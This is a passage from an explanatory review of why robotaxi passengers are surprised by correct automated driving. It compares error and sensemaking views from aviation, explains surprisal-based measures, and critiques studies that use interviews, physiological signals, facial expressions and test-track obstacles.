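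The Austin figure counts only passengers who caused an emergency call, so it leaves out anyone who dozed off and woke at the destination. It shows that some passengers disengage completely, but not how many. Kasendar's car had also done what he asked. He was surprised by the situation he woke up in, and he had missed everything that led to it.

### The car and the passenger detect different things

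Even a passenger who looks up at the right moment may see no reason for what the car is doing. Wiegand, Schmidmaier and colleagues (2019), in *I Drive — You Trust*, created two such situations in a driving simulator. In one, the car slowed down in a forest because of a deer behind a tree. In the other, it stopped at a green light because it had received network data about an emergency vehicle that might cross the junction.

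The 16 participants understood the situations significantly better after they saw a picture of what the car had detected and what it predicted, which suggests that they had lacked information. Some may have missed things in plain view because they were watching a video and counting the people in it while the car drove. Other information may not have been available to them at all. To separate these two explanations, one could run the same scenes with participants who only watch the road. They could see the green light, for example, but still could not know about the ambulance.

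The opposite case, in which passengers see a hazard and the car does not respond as they expect, is more alarming. The couple whose Waymo drove into a construction zone on Highway 101 could see the cones and signs, so they reasonably expected the car to respond to them. Their prediction failed because they assumed that the car had also recognised the cones and signs and would give them as much weight as they did.

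### Passengers expect human driving

Trippe and Mauro point out that a surprised pilot must have had either wrong information or a wrong mental model. The same reasoning applies to passengers. A passenger who does not know about the deer has incomplete information, and might otherwise have predicted the braking. A passenger who sees everything relevant but believes that robotaxis always overtake slow lorries has a faulty model.

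Novakazi (2025), in *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving*, describes a mental model as mostly static knowledge of a system's main features, how its parts work together, and how they will behave in different conditions. The model develops with experience. It also affects what people notice, because earlier experiences and beliefs lead them to focus on some of what they sense and ignore the rest. Novakazi drew on a survey in four countries and three studies on real roads, all about drivers. Robotaxi passengers presumably form mental models in a similar way, but from less information, since they never operate the system.

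Passengers seem to fill gaps in their understanding of the vehicle with optimism and with what they know about human driving. Wiegand and colleagues asked their simulator participants to describe how an autonomous car works and compared their answers with experts'. The participants knew about many of the main components, such as sensors and route planning, but overestimated the car's abilities. One thought it could "foresee dangers". Someone who believes this will expect smooth, early braking and may be unprepared for a late, hard stop.

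Passengers also use their own driving as a guide to what the car will do. In the Eindhoven study, they described behaviour that met their expectations as "what I would do". This works as long as the car follows human habits, but human drivers often bend traffic laws and negotiate with each other through small movements. Robotaxi users in China told Deng and He that the cars lacked these social norms, and that they wanted the cars to pick up on subtle signs in traffic as a person would.

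Some experimental evidence suggests that people carry over expectations from human driving. In a simulator study by Peng, participants rated two human-like driving styles, one defensive and one aggressive, as more natural than a robotic one. However, they rated naturalness and comfort, and a style can feel unnatural without being hard to predict. For example, a car that always stops three metres too early would probably no longer surprise a regular passenger after a few rides, even if it never felt natural.

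### There is no driver to watch

A passenger in an ordinary taxi can see the driver check a mirror, reach for the indicator or lean forward to look round a parked van. These movements often come a second or two before the car does anything. They also show that the driver has noticed something, which may reassure a passenger who has noticed it too.

The evidence that passengers miss these hints is indirect. Some participants in the Eindhoven study tried out of habit to check the rear-view mirror or the indicators, which did not work or were missing. One mentioned watching the steering wheel move. But Dong and colleagues counted only 3 interview passages about the car's interior, compared with 18 about the surroundings and 75 in which people said they followed the vehicle's movement or driving style.

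Those counts are inconclusive because the partition hid the driver and left passengers little to watch. A better test would take passengers over the same route twice, once with the driver visible and once with the driver hidden. Seeing the driver would probably make little difference to anyone absorbed in a video, who would miss the driver's glance as well as the traffic.

### Software updates can make a good mental model wrong

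A software update can change how an entire fleet drives, whereas a human driver's habits change slowly. After Waymo's recall over construction zones, for example, a regular passenger used to the car keeping its speed past a row of cones could be surprised when the new software slowed it down, even though the car had become safer.

Software updates may surprise passengers, although this is inferred from how mental models work, without direct evidence from passengers, drivers or pilots. It is plausible because passengers learn mostly from experience, and experience with the old software would mislead them after an update. Occasional passengers are probably less affected, since they have fewer firm expectations to unlearn.

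### Watching the road can increase surprise

Passengers who pay attention are often surprised less, because they see the red light or the slow lorry before the car responds to it. But Dong and colleagues noticed that people who watched the road also formed their own view of what the car should do, which made any mismatch stand out. The passengers who were surprised by braking on a clear road and by the car's failure to overtake had both been watching the road. Someone watching a video would probably have missed the failure to overtake.

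Knowing the route can help passengers anticipate the vehicle's actions, as can seeing the road ahead. One passenger who came from the area knew the vehicle would soon leave the motorway, and so expected the lane changes. But local knowledge would presumably make a missed exit more surprising.

This account rests on interviews with 20 people, 16 of them men. The researchers interpreted the participants' remarks afterwards rather than asking them to identify particular surprises. The account does agree with an argument that Dong and colleagues draw from Banks and Stanton's work on drivers. Banks and Stanton suggested that experienced users may be more prone to automation surprise than novices because their mental models are stronger.

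### Putting a number on surprise

Information theory offers a simple way to express how these causes combine. The surprisal of an event is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that a person gave it beforehand:

surprisal = −log₂(probability)

The unit is the bit. A fair coin that lands heads carries one bit of surprisal, and a certain event carries none.

Suppose a passenger who is reading assigns a probability of 0.01 to hard braking in the next few seconds. If the car then brakes hard, the surprisal is −log₂(0.01), or 6.6 bits. If the passenger had looked up and seen a pedestrian step into the road, the probability might have been 0.6 and the surprisal 0.7 bits. If the passenger had seen an empty road instead, the probability might have been 0.001 and the surprisal 10 bits. Looking up can therefore lower surprisal when the reason for braking is visible and raise it when no reason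 is visible.

Surprisal also applies when the car doesn't do something the passenger expected. If a passenger is 95% sure that the car will move off when the light turns green, they assign a probability of 0.05 to it staying still, which would have a surprisal of 4.3 bits.

The formula also supports Carsten and Martens's prediction that surprises will become rarer but stronger as automation improves. Each tenfold drop in an event's probability adds about 3.3 bits of surprise. Suppose a car brakes hard in ten of 1,000 similar moments, and passengers know roughly how often this happens. Each event carries 6.6 bits, for a total of 66. If an improved car brakes hard only once in 1,000 such moments, and passengers have learned this, that event carries 10 bits. Total surprise is much lower, but the remaining event is more surprising than any of the original ten.

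The surprisal of an event depends on how likely the passenger thought it was, not on the car's actual record. Someone on a first ride who half expects the car to malfunction will find hard braking less surprising than a regular passenger who has had fifty smooth rides. Surprisal also doesn't measure how unpleasant an event is, so an unexpected free upgrade and an unexpected emergency stop could have the same surprisal.

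In *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), Waymo researchers Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström identify another problem with surprisal, which is above zero even for the most likely outcome. Braking for the pedestrian still carries 0.7 bits, although the passenger thought it would probably happen. They cite an earlier experiment in which people reported no surprise when the most expected event occurred.

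Their alternative, Residual Information, is the logarithm of the ratio of the most likely outcome's probability to the probability of what happened. If the car can only brake hard or not brake hard, braking for the pedestrian now scores zero because it was the more likely outcome. For the passenger who was reading, the most likely outcome was no hard braking, with a probability of 0.99, so the score is log₂(0.99/0.01), which is still 6.6 bits. The measure therefore removes the surprise that people don't report and leaves other scores almost unchanged.

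### Surprise as a change of belief

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes a person's beliefs by comparing the probabilities they gave to different possibilities before and after it. Suppose a car brakes hard and the passenger then sees a cat run clear of the wheels. The braking was improbable, so its surprisal was high, but the passenger's beliefs about how the car drives hardly change. If there is no cat, the braking is just as improbable, but the Bayesian surprise about the car is greater because the passenger may begin to suspect that it sometimes brakes for nothing.

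Dinparastdjadid and colleagues applied both kinds of measure to real traffic recorded by Waymo's vehicles. They used a machine-learning model that predicts where another vehicle is likely to be over the next few seconds, with a probability for each position. To calculate surprisal, they compared a vehicle's actual position with the prediction from one second earlier. To calculate Bayesian surprise, they measured how much two predictions about the same future moment, made two seconds apart, differed. When a car suddenly starts to brake, its position barely changes at first, but the prediction of where it will be next changes a great deal, so measures that compare predictions can detect some surprising actions earlier.

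Bayesian surprise also has a weakness, because it registers information that changes people's beliefs without surprising them. A car on a motorway may have its indicator on because the driver is about to change lanes or forgot to switch it off. Both explanations are plausible, so learning which is true should surprise nobody, but the Bayesian measure still rises. The researchers therefore devised Antithesis, a measure that counts only evidence that makes a previously unexpected outcome more likely.

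The researchers tested the measures on two events, a car that suddenly cut in front of another and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn. Antithesis was zero more often than Bayesian surprise, as they had intended. Two hand-picked events demonstrate the method but do not show how well it works in general, and the researchers did not compare the scores with anyone's reported surprise.

The work models how surprising one road user's behaviour is to another, but does not model passengers. To adapt it to a robotaxi, researchers would need to replace predictions based on the vehicle's sensors with predictions based on what a particular passenger had seen and learned, which might be very little if the passenger had just looked up from a video.

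They would also need a different rule for which events to count. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues suggest ignoring surprising behaviour that doesn't affect what the observer is doing on the road, such as a stop on a parallel street. A passenger isn't doing anything on the road, but still feels the brakes and wants to arrive. The researchers mention a broader theory that may suit passengers better, in which making slower progress than expected counts as surprising. A driver can respond by speeding up or by expecting to arrive later, but a passenger in a stationary robotaxi can usually only expect to arrive later.

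## Can a vehicle that drives correctly still surprise its passengers?

A car can drive safely and legally and still surprise its passenger, who may know less than the car or might have driven differently. Dong and colleagues conclude from their rides near Eindhoven that surprise is a normal part of how people and automated systems interact, and that designers should do more than try to prevent it. This puts them on one side of an older debate about whether a pilot's surprise is a lapse of attention or a sign that the pilot's understanding no longer fits the situation.

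### An easy route with a staged surprise

Dong and colleagues wanted to know whether passengers are surprised when nothing goes wrong, so they chose 17 km of undemanding road with no traffic lights, intersections or pedestrian crossings. The car left a roundabout, drove along an 80 km/h motorway, merged onto a faster one, then went through a second roundabout and finished on a slower motorway. All 20 participants rode the route twice while watching the animal videos.

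The researchers trained four people as hidden drivers and gave them a script. The drivers were to change lanes, sometimes all the way to the far left, overtake and pull back in, merge onto the motorway, and slow down suddenly near a speed camera. The passengers did not know about the script. Traffic affected how closely the drivers could follow it, so no two passengers had quite the same ride.

Passengers wore a wristband on both rides, but it was active on only one. On that ride, an experimenter in the front seat triggered it by hand, making it vibrate for one second just before a roundabout or a scripted manoeuvre. Passengers knew that it would vibrate before certain events, but not which ones, so they could tell that something was about to happen but not what. They did not have to respond.

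The wristband may have begun as a way to reduce surprise. *On-road exploration of interaction design in automated vehicles to reduce automation surprise* (Dong, 2023) presents data that probably come from the same project. The 2025 paper instead treats the vibration as a research tool for marking moments that passengers might later reflect on. It analyses the two rides together, so it does not show whether the wristband made surprises less frequent.

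After the second ride, the researchers interviewed each passenger for 20 minutes. They asked whether passengers could perceive, anticipate and react in time to what the car did, and whether anything had been surprising or hard to interpret. They did not define automation surprise for the passengers. Two researchers then sorted the transcripts by theme.

The largest theme, with 95 passages, covered what passengers felt informed, confused or unsure about and how they thought the car should communicate. Another 79 passages concerned perceiving and interpreting the car's actions, but only 10 concerned anticipating them. These figures count remarks, so they don't show how often passengers were surprised.

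### Who was surprised, and by what

The clearest surprises in the interviews were the unexplained braking, the failure to overtake a slow car, and lane changes that passengers noticed only afterwards. The scripted braking is a poor example of correct driving. People brake suddenly at speed cameras because they have been speeding or fear they have. An automated car that kept to the limit would have no reason to, and braking hard on a clear motorway could endanger the car behind. Staying behind a slow car and changing lanes smoothly are better examples, because a careful automated car might well do both.

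The two passengers whom the paper quotes on unexplained braking were among the most sceptical of the 20 participants. Before the rides, participants rated their attitude to automated vehicles from 0 (looking forward to them very much) to 5 (highly sceptical), and only these two and one other chose 3 or more. Sceptics may be quicker to notice unexplained braking, or quicker to complain about it, but two people are too few to show this, especially since the researchers chose which remarks to quote.

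How much passengers looked up varied greatly among them and was a poor indicator of how distracted they felt. Without the vibrations, reported distraction correlated with the number of short glances (0.52) and the time spent looking around (0.43). With the vibrations, these correlations fell to 0.17 and zero.

The drop may be due to chance. In a group of 20, a measured correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8, and a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true value from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the drop is real, one possible reason is that the wristband made even people who did not otherwise feel distracted look up.

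Several passengers mentioned this effect of the wristband. One tended to look up at each vibration. Another was so worried about not knowing when the next warning would come that they watched the road most of the time. A third felt both more distracted and more confident. The vibrations therefore changed what the researchers were studying, since a passenger who looks up just before a lane change can form an expectation about it.

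### A lapse of attention or a broken frame

Aviation researchers have explained automation surprise in two ways. One, the error view, attributes it to paying too little attention to automation or relying on it too much. Its main source is Parasuraman and Manzey's (2010) review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Complacency here means monitoring the automation too little, and automation bias means accepting its suggestions instead of checking for oneself.

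*Models of Automation Surprise*, by de Boer and Dekker, describes a theory in which people learn to be careless after a long period without any sign of trouble. Their attention drifts and they lose track of the situation. Even one event in which the automation contradicts their expectations may then considerably reduce their trust in it.

The sensemaking view starts from a person's current explanation of events, called a frame. In *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016) interviewed 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 10,900 flight hours, and collected 48 cases of surprise. They describe a continuous cycle in which the frame produces expectations, the expectations guide what the pilot looks at, and what the pilot sees confirms or changes the frame. The pilot is surprised when something does not fit the frame.

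The pilot may then explain the oddity away and keep the frame, extend the frame to include it, or compare other frames and switch to a better one. Rankin and colleagues added two responses to an earlier version of this theory. Sometimes pilots had to switch frames within seconds, and sometimes they gave up looking for an explanation and acted anyway.

In one aviation case, a first officer alone in the cockpit saw a fuel imbalance warning and found a 600 kg difference between the wing tanks. He decided there was a leak. When the captain came back, both pilots worked through the leak checklist, looked for evidence that supported their idea, and shut down a healthy engine. The real fault was a damaged valve. It is hard to describe this as complacency, because the pilots were paying close attention, but their belief that there was a leak directed their attention to the wrong evidence.

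In another case, a crew received an airspeed warning although all the airspeed indicators agreed. More odd warnings followed, and the aircraft began to climb when it should have been descending. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain switched off the automation and flew by hand. A robotaxi passenger who cannot explain what the car is doing cannot take over, and may have to either keep wondering or return to the video they were watching.

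Frames also help explain the Eindhoven interviews. One passenger did not try to predict anything and compared the ride to being on a train, where people don't usually wonder why the driver has slowed down. Another compared it to being in a taxi, where passengers may well have opinions about the driving. But the comparisons did not always match behaviour. The passenger who said it was like being at home kept watching the road for fear of the next vibration.

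The error view is hard to apply to passengers. Calling someone's attention inadequate requires a standard for how much they should have given, and a passenger in a Level 4 car does not have to give any. The theory's account of how attention drifts still applies, since a person absorbed in a video will miss things, but missing them is no longer an error.

### What 200 pilots reported

De Boer and Dekker tested the two views against each other by deriving three pairs of predictions and comparing them with answers from the survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots. In it, pilots were asked to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 described a case.

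| Question | Error view predicts | Sensemaking view predicts | Pilots' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did trust in the automation fall? | Considerably, even after one event | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change; 9% reported a drop of 4 or more on a scale from 1 to 6 |
| Who or what discovered the problem? | An alerting system or another pilot | The pilot | The pilot in 89% of cases, an alerting system in 7%, a colleague in 5% |
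| What caused it? | Too much trust and poor awareness of the situation | Lack of knowledge about the automation | System malfunction in 63% of cases, wrong manual input in 24%, lack of system knowledge in 19%, too much trust in 38 cases, poor awareness in 25 |

De Boer and Dekker concluded that the sensemaking view fitted better on all three counts. The result on trust is the most convincing, although pilots whose trust did not change are also consistent with the error view, in which one event *may* reduce trust considerably but does not have to.

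The result on discovery is weaker because of the survey's wording. Someone who remembers exclaiming "What is it doing now?" has usually noticed the problem personally. Pilots may have been less likely to think of cases where a colleague or an alarm alerted them. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that people may prefer to remember problems they discovered themselves.

Pilots most often blamed a system malfunction, which neither view had predicted. De Boer and Dekker took this to mean that the pilots had not understood the system, because aircraft systems are highly reliable. Their result on causes depends on this reinterpretation. They may be largely right, since equipment was blamed for only a minority of the surprises in the American incident reports that Trippe and Mauro analysed. But the pilots did not say they had misunderstood the system, and nobody checked whether their aircraft had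 malfunctioned.

The percentages also make excessive trust look rarer than it was. De Boer and Dekker give its share as 12%, which is 38 of the 315 causes pilots listed, but each pilot could name several causes. Those 38 mentions amount to 21% of the 180 cases. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of cases, as the 63% for malfunctions is, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

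In their separate analysis of the survey, de Boer and Hurts found more surprises among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes, and during duty periods longer than eight hours. They attribute surprise to the complexity of the system and its interface rather than to cognitive errors. The finding about complex modes supports their explanation, but the one about long duty periods fits cognitive errors equally well, because tired people pay less attention. The survey is good evidence that a surprise need not destroy trust, but it does not settle which explanation is right.

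### Is surprise a normal part of riding?

Dong and colleagues show that passengers can be surprised on an easy route, without any emergency or obvious malfunction. Their claim that this is normal is harder to support, partly because "normal" could mean either that surprises are frequent or that they are nothing to worry about.

They do not report how many surprises occurred per ride, and some of the events that might have caused surprise were scripted. Even for pilots, surprise is fairly rare per trip. Pilots in the Dutch survey reported about three surprises a year, and half of them flew at least 28 flights a month, so a typical pilot would have roughly one surprise per hundred flights.

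The participants were also an unusual group. Most were men, 19 of the 20 were 33 or younger, and most were looking forward to automated cars. The researchers excluded people who were prone to motion sickness, who may be the most bothered by an unexpected lane change. Older or more anxious passengers might be surprised more often or mind it more.

The researchers decided afterwards which remarks counted as surprise, so they may have included irritation or ordinary curiosity about the road. They accept that this makes different forms of surprise harder to compare. Ngo and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity in their simulator by asking people, after each interaction, to rate separately how unexpected, confusing and frustrating the system's behaviour was.

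Dong and colleagues write of surprise when the system performs correctly, but no automated system was driving. The passengers were reacting to four human drivers while imagining a machine, which is the study's most serious weakness. Deng and He object that hidden drivers cannot faithfully reproduce how real robotaxis drive. The car also had no display to explain its actions, because the researchers wanted to see how people coped without one. A robotaxi with a good screen might cause fewer surprises.

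Researchers could test how much of the surprise came from automation by repeating the rides and telling half the passengers that a person was driving behind the partition. If both groups were equally puzzled by the braking, the cause would be that they could not see the driver or the reason for braking, which would also be true in the back of a windowless van.

Better evidence that correct driving can surprise people comes from outside the laboratory. Robotaxi passengers in China described vehicles that waited, gave way or took a longer route because they followed the rules. Their accounts support the basic finding of the Eindhoven study, but not its claim about how ordinary such moments are.

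### What each view asks of designers

On the error view, surprises are defects that better design can reduce. For pilots, de Boer and Dekker associate this view with training individuals. That is odd, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias and that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Training is hardly an option for passengers, so the car would have to warn them before it did something unexpected, or drive so that it needed no warning.

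No single setting for the wristband's warnings would suit all the passengers. Some found the wristband useful, but others thought it unnecessary, and one disliked "the constant report from the car" in such simple situations. Another wanted more warnings, including when other vehicles came close.

According to the sensemaking view, designers should also help passengers recover from surprises. Dong and colleagues recommend interfaces that let passengers move freely between their own activities and the road, and that help them work out what is happening when they look up. For example, the car might keep the reason for a sudden stop on the screen long enough for a passenger to put down a book and read the explanation. The researchers also suggest studying surprises to find out where passengers misunderstand the car.

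On the sensemaking view, pilots should practise handling ambiguous situations. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, tried this and found that pilots did more to prepare for possible problems. Several behaviours were associated with better performance, but the associations were not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, discusses an accident for which no suitable training or written guidance existed, and argues for examining the whole system, including its culture and older equipment, instead of individual performance.

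Calling surprise normal could also give manufacturers an excuse not to fix bad driving. Cockpit designers used to answer complaints by saying that the automation had worked as designed, and a robotaxi company could say the same about harsh braking. One way to decide what needs fixing is to ask whether passengers still object once they know the reason. They will probably accept that the car stayed behind a slow vehicle because its exit was coming up, but they will probably still object to it braking hard for a speed camera.

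## How do researchers measure a passenger's surprise?

Researchers mostly measure surprise by asking passengers about it, during the ride or soon afterwards. They also record glances, facial expressions, heart rate, sweating and brain activity, which can show when a passenger reacted but rarely why. A racing heart may come from surprise, fear or sudden braking, and many surprised people show nothing on their faces.

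Reisenzein, Meyer and Niepel (2012), in *Surprise*, define surprise as the mental reaction to unexpectedness, which comes with a characteristic feeling and may also affect behaviour and the body. An earlier experiment, *Exploring the strength of association between the components of emotion syndromes*, found that these parts are only loosely linked, except for a strong link between thinking that something was unexpected and feeling surprised. This favours measuring surprise by asking people, since they can report both the thought and the feeling.

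### Where to run the study

Each setting gives up something in realism, safety or repeatability.

| Setting | Realism | Risk | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | No motion, and the viewer is not going anywhere | None | Everyone sees the same event |
| Simulator | Some simulators move, but passengers know they cannot crash | Little beyond motion sickness | Very high |
| Hidden-driver vehicle | Real roads and motion, but a human's driving | The same as ordinary traffic | Low, because traffic and drivers vary |
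| Test track | Real motion without ordinary traffic | Low, with soft obstacles and a supervisor | High |
| Real robotaxi | The actual service | The same as ordinary traffic | Very low, because researchers cannot make the car brake |

van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, show how much control a simulator offers. They took the recorded motion of a real car on an airfield and replayed it on a moving platform for 32 people, with and without a pedestrian crossing in front. When the car drove calmly, the pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort. When it drove more dynamically, the pedestrian doubled the drop in comfort, although the car's movements were the same. It would be very hard to change only the pedestrian on a real road.

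The danger was imaginary, though, and nobody used the emergency stop button. The researchers discarded the ratings of one participant who gave unrealistic scores and later said it was normal for a car to "nudge" a pedestrian.

Hidden-driver vehicles let researchers study a whole trip. *A Wizard of Oz Study on Passengers' Experiences of a Robo-Taxi Service* (2020) describes an electric car that 10 people could use for a week in everyday life. The researchers filmed 33 rides and interviewed everyone before and after the week. They studied hailing, pickup and drop-off as well as the ride, so they could observe problems that a staged braking event would miss. But the passengers were reacting to a human's driving, as in the Eindhoven study.

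*Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxi* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied 30 first-time riders in a real robotaxi service, on a 15 km route through Guangzhou in a Pony.ai car with no safety driver. The riders thought aloud for about 40 minutes and rated their trust every two minutes. Two experimenters rode with them, and the riders could not use their phones, so they probably watched the road more than ordinary passengers do. Eleven riders described sudden braking, emergency steering or abrupt lane changes, but their reactions are hard to compare because each rider experienced different events.

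### Asking passengers

An interview can reveal what a passenger expected and why, which no sensor can. But people forget, and they may come up with an explanation later and remember it as what they thought at the time. Having passengers think aloud during the ride reduces this problem, although talking about the ride also makes them pay more attention to it.

The remarks Wang and colleagues recorded also show that a sudden manoeuvre does not always surprise passengers. Some riders said they expected abrupt moves from a robotaxi, so a researcher who counted every hard stop as a surprise would have misclassified their reactions.

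Short ratings are easier to compare, but the questions have to be specific. Ngo and colleagues collected separate ratings of unexpectedness, confusion and frustration for three types of staged event, meant to cause only surprise, confusion or frustration. Only the frustration ratings differed between all three types. The unexpectedness and confusion ratings did not distinguish the events meant to confuse people from those meant to frustrate them. People rated the events meant to cause only surprise as the least unexpected, perhaps because the reasons soon became clear.

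Some participants may also have learned to expect the surprises, because they went through nine series of four interactions and the surprising one always came third.

*Measuring Passengers' Comfort and Perceived Safety in Automated Driving* (Peng, Bazilinskyy and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar trade-off in questionnaires about comfort and perceived safety. A single question is quick but may oversimplify, while a long questionnaire is impractical during a ride. Researchers have also used scales with 5, 11 and 100 points and labelled them differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

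Continuous ratings show when discomfort began and how long it lasted. In *TRUCE-AV*, a simulator study by Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues (2025), 31 people squeezed a lever harder as they became more uncomfortable and gave a trust rating after each event. Van Elburg and colleagues used a knob instead, and most participants gave similar ratings when they repeated a ride. A few misunderstood the knob or seemed to forget it until the end.

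Levers and knobs are imperfect measures of surprise because they record discomfort, which people can feel without being surprised, and because they give passengers a reason to keep monitoring the ride. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, Xiaolin He, Jork Stapel and colleagues (2022) had 25 people rate risk and trust aloud after each merging or hard-braking event in a simulator. Spoken ratings would leave a passenger's hands free, but these participants were supervising a Level 2 car and so were already watching the road.

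It can also be hard to tell whether two ratings measure different things. On the second drive in the TRUCE-AV study, ratings of discomfort and trust had a correlation of −0.97. Discomfort may have strongly reduced trust, or people may have answered both questions from one overall impression.

### Eyes, skin and heart

Eye tracking shows where passengers look but not what they understand. In the Eindhoven study, glances did not even reliably indicate how distracted people felt when they wore the wristband.

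Skin conductance rises with sweat gland activity, which people cannot consciously control. Van Elburg and colleagues point out that skin conductance, heart activity and pupil size each respond in much the same way to feeling unsafe, motion sickness and mental workload. These signals reflect arousal, meaning how activated the body is. A passenger can be aroused by a sharp bend they saw coming, or surprised by a gentle lane change that hardly affects their body, and neither reaction shows that they trust the car less.

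Heart rate might help distinguish startle from surprise. According to research cited in *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (Sharma, Duchevet and colleagues, 2025), the heart speeds up after a startle and slows down after a surprise. Harsh braking can cause both reactions at once, so their effects on heart rate may partly cancel out.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a computer could tell startle from surprise. They used recordings of 34 people doing a cockpit-style task. Half heard a 100-decibel noise, and the other half saw the display suddenly switch to reverse video. By combining heart, skin, blood-flow and breathing signals, the best models identified the right event 85.7% of the time. But the researchers held back only a fifth of the samples for testing, or about seven, so one more error would lower the score by about 14 percentage points.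 The models may also have learned to tell a noise from a visual change, which is easier than telling startle from surprise.

The evidence from cars is weaker. In the TRUCE-AV study, the best model based on heart rate, gaze and facial expression explained only about 17% of the variation in comfort. Another model predicted trust ratings with 94% accuracy, but this figure is probably too high. Bhalla and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second windows that each began a tenth of a second after the previous one, so nearly identical windows may have appeared in both the training and the test data. Heart rate contributed least to the trust predictions.

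These signals are also harder to measure in real vehicles because movements of the body and the car disturb them, as Peng and colleagues note. Hard braking moves both the passenger and the car. *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction* (2026) describes a study in which passengers wore a brain-activity headband, a smartwatch and a breathing belt in an autonomous car in busy traffic. Their fastest breathing tended to occur at similar places on the route, which suggests that something there affected several of them. The researchers still needed voice recordings to relate the fast breathing to what the car did.

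### Faces

Researchers cannot rely on facial expression to detect surprise, because most surprised adults do not make the familiar face. *Evidence for Strong Dissociation Between Emotion and Facial Displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments. According to Schuetzwohl and Reisenzein, the researchers surprised participants by, for example, faking a computer breakdown or slipping a participant's own photograph into a series of portraits. Most of the 220 participants reported surprise or behaved as if surprised, but only 4% to 25% showed it on their faces, usually just by raising their eyebrows. Nobody showed the full expression, with raised eyebrows, wide eyes and an open mouth.

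Van Elburg and colleagues had similar results in their simulator. They analysed 24 faces during the most uncomfortable ride, in which the car braked hard for the pedestrian. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction, although people's comfort ratings fell. Of the other nine, eight looked happy at some point, possibly from relief, and only four looked surprised. When participants repeated the ride, only one showed the same reaction as strongly.

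Ngo and colleagues found that blinking and mouth movements differed on average between types of event. Some people in the group barely reacted, so these averages do not show that a car could recognise surprise in a particular passenger.

### Deer and child dummies on a test track

Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues (2025), in *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events*, measured passengers' reactions in a real car. Each of 41 adults rode around the ZalaZONE test track in Hungary twice, once with a professional driver driving and once in self-driving mode. About half had the human-driven run first. Each run lasted about three minutes, at up to 60 km/h. The passenger sat in front beside the driver, who let go of the wheel in self-driving mode, and two experimenters sat behind.

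A dummy deer stood about halfway round the route and a dummy child near the end. The car swerved quickly to avoid each, but not hard enough to endanger anyone wearing a seat belt.

The researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography, or EEG. They calculated two scores from the strength of brain waves at different frequencies. The first compares alpha waves, at 8 to 12 cycles per second, on the two sides of the forehead:

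frontal alpha asymmetry = log₁₀(right alpha power) − log₁₀(left alpha power)

Researchers read a higher value on the first score as a more positive attitude, or a readiness to approach, and a lower value as a tendency to withdraw. The second score, for arousal, is the ratio of the power of faster brain waves to the power of alpha waves. The team also counted blinks and measured how varied the passengers' eye and head movements were across timescales.

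Asymmetry was lower in self-driving mode, which suggests that passengers felt somewhat less positive about it. The difference was modest, and the obstacles did not affect it. Arousal did not change significantly with the driving mode or the obstacles.

Passengers' eye movements became more varied at the deer but not at the child, which stood on a straight stretch where passengers could see it from far away. Their side-to-side head movements became more varied at both obstacles. They also blinked less at the obstacles. On the smooth parts of the route, they blinked less in self-driving mode than with the human driver, but this difference shrank when an obstacle appeared.

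In this study, the obstacle was the unexpected event. Most passengers would want the car to swerve round a deer, so their reactions are poor evidence about automation surprise. The passengers also took the same route twice, so the dummy obstacles were probably much less surprising the second time. The researchers acknowledge that some of the head movement may have come from passengers steadying themselves as the car swerved.

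In self-driving mode, the car replayed a human driver's recorded movements instead of making its own driving decisions. Its peak acceleration differed from the human run's by only 0.02 g on average, so passengers felt nearly the same motion while knowing that nobody was steering. This helped the comparison, but it provides little evidence of how passengers would react to a robotaxi's own driving style.

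The lack of a change in arousal is inconclusive. The researchers averaged the EEG over each obstacle section, which lasted more than 20 seconds, so a reaction of a second or two could easily disappear in the average. They also left out the EEG data of nine people because of body movements or recording faults.

An earlier pilot by the same group, *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* (Palatinus, Volosin and colleagues, 2022), also found a less positive response to self-driving than to human driving and no difference in arousal. In the pilot, 38 volunteers rode in a Tesla on an airport runway without obstacles. The human drive always came first, so boredom or growing familiarity could have explained the result. The later study varied the order and found the same thing, which makes those explanations less likely.

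### Answering emails behind a stationary truck

*Typology of Behavioral and Emotional Reactions to Uncomfortable Automated Driving Operations* (Beggiato, Hollander and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator study in which the surprise came more from the car's own behaviour. The 74 participants, aged 19 to 75, made four drives, each leading to a stationary truck at the end of a traffic jam. On the third, the automated car slowed down early and smoothly. On the fourth, while the participants were answering emails on a laptop, it began braking only 30 metres from the truck, at 60 km/h, and stopped three metres behind it.

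The passengers already knew the truck by then, so the late braking was the main thing that could still surprise them. The researchers sorted the passengers into five groups by what they did over the last 200 metres. Software also scored the surprise in their faces from 0 to 100 whenever they looked ahead. The last column shows how far a passenger's highest score exceeded their average on an earlier, uneventful stretch.

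| Group | People | What they did | Time looking ahead | Rise in facial surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticed | 7 | Kept working and never looked up | 0% | Not measured |
| Quick check | 11 | Glanced up with their hands still on the keyboard | 9.5% | 4.8 |
| Observation | 22 | Stopped working and watched | 20.6% | 9.7 |
| Quick take-over | 23 | Braked or steered at the last moment | 45.1% | 9.2 |
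| Planned take-over | 11 | Watched early and took control in good time | 64.3% | 3.8 |

The automation could have handled the stop, but 34 people took over. One pressed the brake and the accelerator together and hit the truck. This was a Level 3 car. Robotaxi passengers do not have these pedals, so people who would have taken over might instead watch, tense up or look for a stop button.

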